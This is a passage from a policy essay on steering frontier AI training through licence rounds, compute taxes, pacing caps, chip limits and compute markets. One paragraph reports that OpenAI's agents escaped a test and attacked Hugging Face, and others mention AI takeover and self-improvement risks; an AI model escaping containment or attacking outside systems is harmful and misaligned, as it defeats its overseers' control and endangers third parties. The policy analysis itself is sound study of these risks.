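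But a deadline could discourage caution. A developer that finds a dangerous ability halfway through training should stop, and it is less likely to do so if it would then lose the licence. The regulator could pause the deadline when an independent evaluator confirms the problem. It would also have to decide whether to reissue surrendered rights or cancel them, as with unsold permits.

Before each new round, the government reviews what happened and changes the number of licences, the scoring weights or the conditions. Existing winners keep their old terms except in an emergency, so they can plan, while new applicants face the updated ones. A standing licence can also change, but the regulator must decide when to reopen the terms and how to treat existing holders.

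### Officials' discretion

The events of June 2026 show why people worry about giving officials this much power. Bullock argues that the government acted against Anthropic without due process, using legal powers that Congress had not designed for AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

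The June restrictions happened without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one doesn't remove officials' discretion. A licensing round based on a statute would be more open, because the government would publish the criteria and the marks, and losing applicants could go to court. The Center for American Progress wants similar protections, including mandatory disclosure and judicial review, for any power to restrict a model.

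Still, a round makes each decision more contentious than a standing licence does. An official who is too generous to one developer also denies a licence to another. With research weighted at half, one extra mark for D's safety research would raise its score from 6.0 to 6.5 and put it ahead of F. Anonymous applications wouldn't help much, since anyone qualified to mark them would probably recognise the work of the few frontier developers.

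### Promises that are hard to enforce

Sen. Sanders's office cites pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt unsafe development. These pledges are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. A licence would make such pledges legally binding, but that only matters if the regulator can detect violations and act on them.

Bullock gives two examples of how this can fail. California requires developers to publish a safety framework, and he says xAI meets this requirement with a document that describes its practices only in general terms. The draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have penalised a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but didn't clearly require the developer to act on the auditor's findings.

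Fines may also be too small. The FRONTIER Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office. One violation that lasted a year could cost at most $365 million, less than a fifth of the value of a $2 billion training run. Withholding compute is a stronger penalty because the developer has to keep its promise before it gets the compute.

Milestones stop being effective once training ends, but some promises, such as monitoring the model or publishing research, run for years after that. The deposit helps enforce these promises, and so does scoring developers on past conduct. Suppose the panel multiplies each score by the share of promises the developer kept in the last round. If D kept 80 per cent and its rivals kept all of theirs, D's winning score of 6.8 under the first set of weights would fall to 5.4, and F would replace it. The panel would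 need a default share for newcomers that neither excludes them nor rewards a company for applying under a new name.

Some promises are also much easier to check than others. An auditor can confirm that a developer gave outside testers eight weeks with a model, but will find it harder to tell whether $200 million of safety research was new and useful or just relabelled work the company would have done anyway. A cautious regulator will give more weight to promises it can check, and those may not be the ones that matter most.

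### When scoring becomes prescription

Developers will write their programmes to fit the scorecard, just as they would tailor their work to a published table of risk multipliers. Applicants in the next round will copy the programmes that won. After a few rounds, the government may have prescribed a single way of making AI safe without deciding to.

This would do less harm if officials knew which methods worked. Khan points out that nobody has agreed on how to measure loss of control over an AI system or progress towards systems that improve themselves. If officials marked applicants in those areas, they would reward good results on whichever tests happened to exist. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulating too early could lock in poor rules, and want regular, technically informed reviews to update the requirements.

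Regular rounds provide a date for that review, but the government can't change the terms at will. Khan notes that under American administrative law, changes to binding requirements need public notice, a chance to comment and a reasoned explanation. With yearly rounds, the government would have little time for this between seeing the results of one set of training runs and setting the terms for the next.

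The panel could mark applicants on how well they would meet a goal and let them choose the method. For example, it might ask how a developer would discover dangerous abilities before release, without listing the tests. That leaves more room for new ideas, but officials would have to use more judgment, which brings back the problem of discretion. As a compromise, the panel could use a fixed checklist for security and basic testing and reserve perhaps a fifth of the marks for measures that applicants design themselves.

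## The case for steering by tax terms

Unlike scored rounds, a tax doesn't require officials to decide whose safety plan is best. Anyone who pays it may train as many models as they like, and developers drop the runs that are no longer worth the cost. A lower rate for careful developers would reward them much as a risk multiplier does.

Taxes also have practical advantages over licences. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that tax authorities already know how to collect and audit, and companies already employ accountants. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. The money could also pay for oversight. For 2026, Congress gave the federal centre that tests AI models at most $10 million. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run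 of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion, so a 20 per cent tax would raise about $280 million.

### Chips, computing and profits

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish taxes on stocks from taxes on flows. A stock tax falls on equipment such as chips and data centres, while a flow tax falls on the services the equipment provides, such as the tokens (small pieces of text) that a chatbot company sells.

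A tax on owning AI chips (a stock tax) and a tax on using them (a flow tax) give developers different incentives. Suppose a government charges $3,200 a year for each chip. An owner who runs the chip for 8,000 hours a year pays 40 cents an hour, and one who runs it for 4,000 hours pays 80 cents. An extra training run on chips the developer already owns adds nothing to its tax bill, so a stock tax discourages buying chips but encourages owners to keep them running. A flow tax of 40 cents per chip-hour makes every run more expensive, including runs on chips the developer already owns.

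Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on the AI services that consumers buy, with an exemption for businesses. They would mostly keep compute taxes for a future in which autonomous AI systems own much of the economy's capital, and even then they would exempt AI development. But a government that wants to steer frontier training has to tax that development. Their paper doesn't settle whether doing so is wise, because it is about raising revenue and largely sets aside taxes meant to change behaviour. The one exception is taxes that push companies to invent tools that help workers instead of replacing them, and even that effect fades once human labour has lost most of its economic value.

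Faivre and Cen compare possible taxes by what each would cover. A token tax would not cover most of the work of training a new model. A tax on rented compute would cover training, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. An electricity tax on data centres would cover all their work, including work unrelated to AI. They think a tax should fall close to the source when production itself causes the harm and the harm is hard to reverse. If the concern is dangerous models, this favours taxing training runs rather than chatbot subscriptions. Like Christoph, though, they worry that developers would dodge a size threshold.

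A government could instead attach a **royalty** (a share of revenue) or a **profit share** to a licence, as many governments do with oil. Suppose a developer expects to spend $2 billion on a training run and earn $2.1 billion from the model. A 10 per cent royalty would take $210 million and turn the $100 million profit into a $110 million loss, so the developer would cancel the run. A 25 per cent profit share would take only $25 million, and the run would go ahead.

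Korinek and Lockwood make a similar point about economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, so a profit share is a good way to raise money but does little to slow anyone down. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable, so a profit share may not raise much soon.

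A royalty deters the least profitable projects, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous. The developer of a very capable model with millions of customers could easily pay it. A developer that used a dangerous model only internally would have no sales to pay a royalty on.

### Rebates for safety work

A plain compute tax rewards developers only for using less compute, whereas a rebate can directly reward them for using it carefully. Under a 25 per cent profit share, a developer that spends $100 million on safety research already saves $25 million in tax, because research is a deductible cost. But it would save just as much by spending the money on advertising. If the government let developers deduct safety spending twice, the saving would rise to $50 million, and the research would cost the developer $50 million after tax.

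This kind of rebate rewards spending whether or not it achieves anything, and it encourages the same relabelling as a work programme. Faivre and Cen discuss rewarding results instead, with a lower tax on systems that do well on public safety tests. They consider this fragile because companies could game the tests.

Mistakes in judging safety would at least do less damage under a tax than in an auction, partly because a generous score for one developer takes nothing away from another. Suppose the tax is 20 per cent of the cost of a run, multiplied by Christoph's risk multiplier. On a run that costs $1.4 billion, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier changes the tax by $28 million. In the earlier auction, an error of the same size was worth $200 million and could decide which developer got to train its model.

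The lower stakes also weaken the incentive to improve. A developer that lowered its multiplier from 1.5 to 1.0 would save $140 million on the same run, which may be less than the improvements cost. A higher tax would strengthen the incentive but also make errors more expensive.

### A price or a limit

A tax leaves the amount of compute uncertain, while a cap leaves its price uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which uncertainty is worse when a government doesn't know what it costs companies to cut back. A cap is better if harm rises steeply with quantity, and a tax is better if harm rises slowly.

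To apply his result to compute, let c be how fast the value of another unit of compute falls as developers use more, and let h be how fast the harm from another unit rises. The government sets the tax or the cap at the level it expects to be best. It then turns out that every unit is worth u more to developers than the government thought. The tax does better than the cap by

u² × (c − h) ÷ 2c²

This is positive when c is larger than h and negative when h is larger than c.

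Suppose c is $1 million per unit and u is $20 million. Developers would use 20 units more than the government expected under a tax, and no more than it expected under a cap. The best increase is between 0 and 20 units, because the extra compute is worth more than expected but also does harm.

| How fast harm rises (h) | Best increase | Increase under the tax | Increase under the cap | Loss from the tax | Loss from the cap |
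|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25m per unit | 16 units | 20 units | 0 | $10m | $160m |
| $4m per unit | 4 units | 20 units | 0 | $640m | $40m |

Someone who prefers a tax on these grounds has to believe that each extra unit of compute does about as much harm as the one before. That is plausible for electricity use or the spread of misinformation. Preferring a cap requires believing that harm rises sharply past some point, for instance because models above a certain size could help a terrorist make a pandemic virus while smaller models could not.

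They also have to believe they know roughly where the cliff is. Suppose a disaster will happen if total training compute passes a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 10^27 and 10^28 operations. Within that range, every extra operation adds the same amount to the expected harm, so h is zero and Weitzman's rule favours a tax. Someone who is very worried about AI can therefore still have a reason to prefer a tax to a cap, although they would want a very high tax.

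Weitzman's rule concerns the total quantity, but the danger may come from the largest single run. A flat tax doesn't stop a rich developer from paying for an enormous run, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies may come to treat the payment as permission to carry on. A tax rate that rose with run size would discourage very large runs. A government could also tax all big runs and forbid those above a certain size until evaluators understood them better.

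### How much delay a tax would buy

An ordinary tax would slow frontier training very little. The effect depends on the **elasticity of demand**, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 1 per cent rise in price cuts demand by about 0.5 per cent. At that elasticity, if a 20 per cent tax raised the price of compute by the full 20 per cent, developers would use about 9 per cent less compute than they otherwise would (1 − 1.2^(−0.5)).

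The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, growth makes up for a 9 per cent cut in about three weeks. The general formula is

delay in years = e × ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g)

where e is the elasticity without its minus sign, t is the tax rate and g is the yearly growth factor. Here the delay is 0.5 × 0.182 ÷ 1.609, or 0.057 years. If the elasticity is −1 instead, the tax cuts compute by about 17 per cent and the delay is about six weeks.

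| Tax on compute | Delay if elasticity is −0.5 | Delay if elasticity is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 days | 22 days |
| 20% | 21 days | 41 days |
| 100% | 79 days | 157 days |
| 400% | 6 months | 1 year |

The delay also happens only once. After developers adjust to the tax, their compute goes on growing fivefold a year from a slightly lower level. To slow growth to fourfold with an elasticity of −1, the government would have to raise the tax enough to increase the price of compute by another 25 per cent every year. With an elasticity of −0.5, the price would have to rise by 56 per cent every year.

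Both elasticities are assumptions, and the true figure could lie outside this range. Developers racing each other may hardly respond to price. Over several years they might respond more, but partly by finding algorithms that need less compute, which would make the delay to new capabilities shorter than the table shows.

If developers barely react to price, a tax set at the wrong rate won't change their compute use much, which is an advantage under Weitzman's rule. But the tax would also do little to slow development, so a government that wants a delay of a year or more would need either an extraordinarily high tax or a cap.

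### American tax proposals in 2026

Virginia has gone furthest. Its lawmakers approved the country's first excise tax on data centres' electricity use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). They also kept a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, so the state now subsidises chips while taxing the power they use.

House members Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a token tax, H.R. 10044, in August. Major AI companies would pay the larger of two taxes, one on the value of their tokens and the other on their revenue from AI services. The rates would start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue while unemployment was at or below 5 per cent, and would rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would create jobs in areas such as construction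 and child care. The rising rates would also discourage AI use during a jobs crisis, though the bill's main purpose is to fund the response.

Sen. Ron Wyden would tax the companies that operate data centres. In August he proposed a low single-digit excise tax, according to Becker's *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (2026). On 23 October he released draft text, together with a separate bill to help displaced workers (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The draft would tax gross revenue and take away several existing tax breaks. It does not set the rate but proposes a higher one for data centres that serve the largest cloud companies, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

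It is unclear how much support Wyden's tax has. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes the draft as a joint release with Senators Schumer, Bennet and Warren, but the committee's announcement lists them only as co-sponsors of the bill for displaced workers. Warren has separately called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, which appears to be the least formal of these proposals.

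| Proposal | What it would tax | Status in late November 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Data-centre electricity | Approved | Contribution to energy costs |
| Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | Tokens or AI revenue | House bill | Money for jobs |
| Wyden | Data-centre gross revenue | Discussion draft | Money for displaced workers |
| Warren | AI companies, partly by energy use | Public call | Money for workers |
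| Sanders | One-time 50% tax on three AI companies | Senate bill | Public ownership through shares |
| Moreno | State and local subsidies to data centres | Senate bill | Cancelling the subsidies |

Most of these proposals are meant to raise or redistribute money. Sen. Bernie Moreno's is the clearest attempt to change behaviour, since taxing a subsidy at its full value would leave states little reason to offer the subsidy. None of the six appears to charge more for larger training runs or give a rebate for safety work.

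They would also do little to slow frontier development. Sen. Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10 per cent tax on data-centre revenue, higher than Wyden's original suggestion. Even if data centres passed all of it on to developers, it would delay training by 11 to 22 days at the elasticities used above. A 3 per cent tax would delay it by three to seven days.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Wyden will chair the tax-writing Senate Finance Committee. Mayer Brown thinks a data-centre tax is unlikely to pass alone but could become part of a larger bill, such as one to fund highways. Akin expects Congress to target existing tax breaks first, because some Republicans also want to remove them. Ending one break for AI data centres, as Sen. Mark Warner proposes, would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years.

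### Costs to production, adoption and revenue

Economists usually advise governments not to tax the things companies use to make other things. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) applies this advice to AI. Companies use compute to discover drugs, forecast the weather and detect fraud, so a tax on it would make all of these more expensive. The paper relies on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that under certain conditions a government should tax what people consume rather than what companies use in production.

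That result is about the best way to raise revenue and doesn't rule out taxing a harmful activity. If a training run puts other people at risk, the developer is paying too little for it, and a tax equal to the harm would correct the price. Korinek and Lockwood themselves list taxing such harms among the standard lessons of tax theory.

Albrecht anticipates this reply. He points out that compute may also benefit outsiders, for example by making chips cheaper or enabling other people's inventions, and that those benefits would justify a subsidy. He is sceptical of anyone who claims to know how the harms and benefits balance. This is a good objection to a general tax on compute, but a weaker one against a tax on only the largest training runs, where the case for serious danger is strongest. That tax would not apply to an ordinary weather model, though users of frontier models would still bear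 some of the cost through higher prices.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is more worried about adoption. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, it argues that higher costs would deter small companies in particular from adopting AI, at a time when US productivity is officially forecast to grow by only 1.4 per cent a year until 2035. ITIF also expects investment to move abroad.

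Some supporters want slower adoption. Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". If a tax on training delays new models by three weeks, productivity suffers mainly because everyone gets each new model three weeks late. For delay to do much more damage, the tax would have to slow AI much more, which would also make it a more effective way to pace development. ITIF's argument is stronger against token and electricity taxes, which raise the cost of using existing models.

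ITIF also doubts that governments need the money. It calculates that labour's share of US income, now about 57 per cent, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. If that is right, it weakens the case for taxing AI to replace lost income tax, but not the case for taxing it to reduce danger.

The hardest problem for supporters is that they often want a tax both to raise revenue and to reduce AI use. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center commentary, that these goals conflict. If developers would spend $100 billion on compute without a tax, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, a 20 per cent tax raises about $18 billion and cuts compute by 9 per cent. With an elasticity of −2, the same tax cuts compute by 31 per cent but raises only about $14 billion.

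A government that cares mainly about steering can accept lower revenue, but the conflict between steering and revenue becomes serious once the money has been promised to particular programmes. If a token tax funded housing and child care, any safety measure that reduced AI use would also reduce that funding, giving the people who relied on it a reason to oppose the measure. Safety rebates avoid part of this problem because they can change how developers work without making them train less, but every rebate reduces revenue.

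Gordon and Patel would rather raise money by taxing income from capital more heavily across the whole economy. Supporters of steering could accept that and still want a compute tax. They would base its rate on the harm from training, and no spending programme would depend on its revenue.

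## Two opposing views: set limits directly, or leave compute to the market

An auction or a tax lets a developer train a powerful model if it pays enough. Some people who fear advanced AI don't want that permission to be for sale. Other people don't want the government to ration compute at all, and would leave its allocation to companies and the market.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

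In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI, which means deliberately delaying more capable systems. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, responded in August with four options for regulation within the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would start with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.

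The second option would let some research continue. Each company would have to use perhaps 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research. Auditors then wouldn't need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company has little reason to develop better models if its rivals can read the work. The government would track how fast models were improving and adjust the percentages.

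The third option targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work.

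The length of the wait makes a large difference to how many generations of models a company can produce. Suppose a model takes 90 days to train, and the company can't begin work on the next one until it may use the newest model to help. It could then produce four generations a year with no wait, about two with a 90-day wait and one with a nine-month wait. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could begin the next model with help from older ones.

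The last option would limit risk itself. For example, a company might have to keep the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, below 1 per cent a month. Independent assessors would enforce the limit. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best option in principle because a company could earn more freedom by using safer methods, but they think it is the hardest to carry out well. They came up with all four options in less than a week and call them tentative.

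### A 15 per cent cap on capabilities research

In November, two of the same researchers published a more definite plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would have each company publish audited figures on how it uses its compute. From January 2027, each company could use no more than about 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, which includes training better models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, and using AI internally to help with either. Research that improves both safety and capabilities would count towards the cap.

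Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. To meet the cap, it would have to move about half of its total compute to other uses, such as serving more customers or more safety research.

They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, in line with the earlier estimate for frontier models, its research compute returns to the old level after about a year.

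That calculation assumes that progress depends only on research compute. The delay could be shorter, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first, or longer, because running fewer experiments would slow improvements in algorithms. Either way, the delay happens only once, as with a compute tax, because 15 per cent of a growing total also grows.

A tax would have to be about 330 per cent to cut research compute by the same amount if the price elasticity of demand were −1, and more than 1,700 per cent if it were −0.5.

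Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

### Stopping large training runs

A stricter approach is an international treaty that bans the development of any AI system that uses more than an agreed amount of compute. One draft would also protect whistleblowers and begin negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban. Unlike Christoph's cap on total compute, the treaty would limit the compute for each system, so developers could still build any number of smaller ones.

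In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed building a similar limit into the chips. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to the science magazine Nautilus. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations needed for training. The chips could also block any model that hadn't passed a safety review.

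People could still train models on existing chips, so governments would have to register those chips and check how their owners use them. Fithian expects most of the chips to be easy to find because they are expensive and businesses report such purchases to claim tax deductions. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, so a cheat would have to hide an operation of that size.

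That may not remain true for ten years. If the compute needed to match Astra halved every year, about 100 chips would be enough by the end of the pause. A pause would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms, but it wouldn't stop people from looking for them. The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

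### Why they wouldn't sell permission

The main objection to selling permission is that the government receives the payment while everyone bears the risk. If a training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, no amount of auction revenue makes up for it. An auction with a low enough cap could prevent such runs, but only because of the cap.

Trading creates another problem, because a developer can buy up permits for one very large run but can't buy another company's 15 per cent. A permit market would also take longer to set up, since it needs a regulator, an auction and perhaps risk multipliers, while Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down now with almost no preparation. A government that earned billions from each auction might also be reluctant to cancel the next one.

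These objections to selling permission to build more dangerous systems don't rule out every auction. The AI Futures Project's own Plan A includes auctions of permits to produce chips and robots. If chips could only run inference, there would be no training rights to sell, but a government could still auction the chips.

The proposed limit on risk might even need something like an auction. If the limit applied to each company separately, five companies could each run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month, or about a 45 per cent chance in total over a year if the risks are independent. To keep the whole industry below 1 per cent a month, the government would have to divide the allowed risk among the companies, and selling it is one way to do that.

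### Preparing without committing

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a middle position. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan think the government should prepare to slow AI research but aren't certain it ever should. They take seriously the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but they also expect large benefits from better AI, such as new medicines.

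If slowing down became necessary, the government would first specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once AI crossed that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. It could, for example, tax compute used for automated research and give a rebate for safety work. This would leave companies more choice than a fixed 15 per cent cap, but the delay would be harder to predict.

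In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five conditions for any intervention. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and have few downsides if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. It should also avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

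A plain auction of training permits could fail the last two, since a cautious developer might lose to a richer one and only a few companies would win. The minimum shares for customers do better at spreading existing AI, because they push companies to serve more people with the models they already have.

### Sacks's reply to the companies

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. The next day, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told them to go ahead. The conservative news site Townhall (2026) reproduced his post.

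Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow AI down without anyone's permission. He saw no need for a new approval process, an exemption from antitrust law or outside evaluators for competitors that aren't at the frontier. He wrote that it will look like blackmail if the companies demand their preferred rules before slowing down.

He also thinks ordinary business incentives already favour caution. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company whose product enables a serious cyberattack could face huge lawsuits, and customers avoid models that do things nobody authorised. Sacks argued that after the attack, it made commercial sense for both companies to give up some power for reliability.

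On the market view, a licence or permit is unnecessary because AI companies know the most about their unreleased models and lose money if those models do damage. They can cancel a training run if they think it is too dangerous.

### The cartel charge

Critics also suspect that the companies want rules because they would profit from them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that frontier developers lose money largely because each has to spend heavily to keep up with the others. If two companies both cut their annual research spending from $20 billion to $10 billion, each saves $10 billion and neither falls behind the other. But a third company that kept spending would threaten them both, so they have a reason to want rules that bind it too.

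The magazine compares this to the Great Depression, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. His ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration, through which the US government let industries form cartels. The magazine also cites American railways, which lobbied for published rates so that no company could secretly offer discounts. Audits of AI companies could similarly show whether any of them was cheating on an agreement to slow down. Larsen and Dean count this as an advantage of their audited figures, because rivals could trust a company that claimed to be slowing down.

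The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects the charge to economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. President Trump has asked when an industry's leaders ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and Stigler's theory suggests that they rarely do.

The evaluators' independence is also disputed. METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

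The danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. But this is a good reason to ask who gains under each design. A 15 per cent cap could be very hard on a newcomer. Unless the rules exempted small companies, a startup with 50,000 chips and no customers would have to find other uses for 42,500 of them. An established company could sell the extra compute to its existing customers.

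If licences are free, companies also keep any profits from weaker competition, whereas an auction collects some of them for the public. In the earlier auction without risk multipliers, the two winners paid $4 billion for runs worth $4.6 billion to them. Auctions are therefore less open to the cartel objection than free licences, although they still exclude developers that can't afford to bid.

### Antitrust law

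Companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

A court could treat an agreement between companies to train smaller models or delay new ones as a limit on output. If the agreement's only purpose was to restrict output, even a good safety argument probably wouldn't make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but chose their own development schedules. An existing law on joint research gives them partial protection, though the law firm Holland & Knight thinks the government may need to get involved or Congress may need to pass an exemption.

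This is a problem for Sacks's argument. He rejected an antitrust exemption, but he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the two companies to agree not to build it. Either company can lawfully stop by itself, but the Sherman Act might forbid them from agreeing to stop.

A public licensing scheme or auction would mostly avoid this problem. If Congress limited the number of training licences, developers would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with their rivals. Informal approval from officials would be a much less reliable defence. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, the Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval by government employees didn't give the oil companies immunity.

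Antitrust law would still apply within the scheme. Courts treat bid rigging as automatically illegal, so two developers couldn't agree to take turns skipping the yearly auction, even to slow AI down. A regulator would also have to watch for collusion in the permit market, where a few companies would do all the trading.

A scheme can be legal and still have the economic effects of a cartel. If the law allows only two large training runs a year, the two winners face less competition even if they never speak to each other. Congress would have to decide that the added safety was worth the loss of competition.

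### Private markets in compute

Some economists and traders want a better market for compute, without any limit on how much people use. A company that needs chips often has to ask cloud providers for prices one at a time. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan for a compute market by the exchange operator OneChronos and Auctionomics, the company of the Nobel-winning auction designer Paul Milgrom.

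They would use combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid on packages. A developer might offer one price for a month of uninterrupted time on Nvidia's B200 chips and a lower price for more hours on older H100s. The auction would select the combination of bids that makes the best use of the available chips. These bids work like the all-or-nothing bids for training permits, except that the total supply is whatever chip owners offer.

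The other idea is a futures market, which would let companies fix a price in advance. Suppose a developer plans to rent 10,000 H100s for a month next year, or about 7.3 million chip-hours, and buys futures at $2 an hour. If the rental price rises to $2.50, the developer pays $3.65 million more for the chips but gains the same amount on the futures. If the price falls, the developer loses money on the futures but pays less for the chips.

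CME Group (2026), a large futures exchange operator, planned to launch contracts on 5 October based on H100 and B200 rental prices, but they had not launched by mid-November. In September, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, extended its review to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). It then added at least another 60 days, so trading could begin in early 2027 at the earliest, according to 东方财富网's *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

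The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, supports the idea and has said that the United States can't win the AI race without a strong market of this kind, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The delay is about whether the prices can be trusted, since companies negotiate many chip rentals privately and a few suppliers control much of the market. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, shares the CFTC's worry, 东方财富网 reports. He thinks the contracts would be useful but warns that related companies could trade with each other to create a false impression of demand.

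If regulators worry that a few suppliers could distort compute rental prices, they should worry more about a permit market with only about five buyers. A reliable rental price would still help a government set a reserve price for an auction or estimate the cost of a training run for tax purposes.

Neither kind of private market makes developers pay for harm to outsiders. Supporters expect these markets to attract more investment in data centres, which would increase the supply of compute. That would help if the main problem is that compute is scarce and badly priced, but it would do harm if the main problem is that AI is advancing too quickly.

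### What happened when companies slowed down

Supporters of limits answer Sacks by pointing to competition. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so nobody wants to go first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, but according to Rodriguez it later released Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe.

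Anthropic has since done part of what Sacks suggested. In November, it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Sacks was right that a leading company can slow down without permission, but Anthropic's delay is far shorter than the year that Larsen and Dean want. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, which suggests that two companies can't set the pace for everyone.

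Product liability also protects less well against the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue. Lawsuits are a better deterrent against ordinary cyberattacks, where a court can identify the victims and the company can afford to pay them.

Opponents of limits reply that regulators have bad incentives too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei's November essay discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Lifland and colleagues partly agree, warning that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse their limit on risk. Opponents also worry about handing the lead to China, though ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that limits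 on American compute would reduce the US lead without eliminating it.

A fixed percentage would give officials less room for abuse than a judgment about risk, but someone would still have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. A company accused of using 18 per cent could argue that a fifth of that work was safety research, which would bring it under the cap.

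## Can the licensed quantity be counted, and does it track risk?

Without an accurate total, a company can't meaningfully dispute whether it used 15 or 18 per cent of its compute for research. Auctions and compute taxes also depend on accurate totals. But an accurate count doesn't make a scheme effective, because a developer might build a more dangerous model with less compute. The evidence suggests that counting compute is easier than measuring risk, at least if auditors have access to the companies.

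### Operations, chip-hours or a company's total

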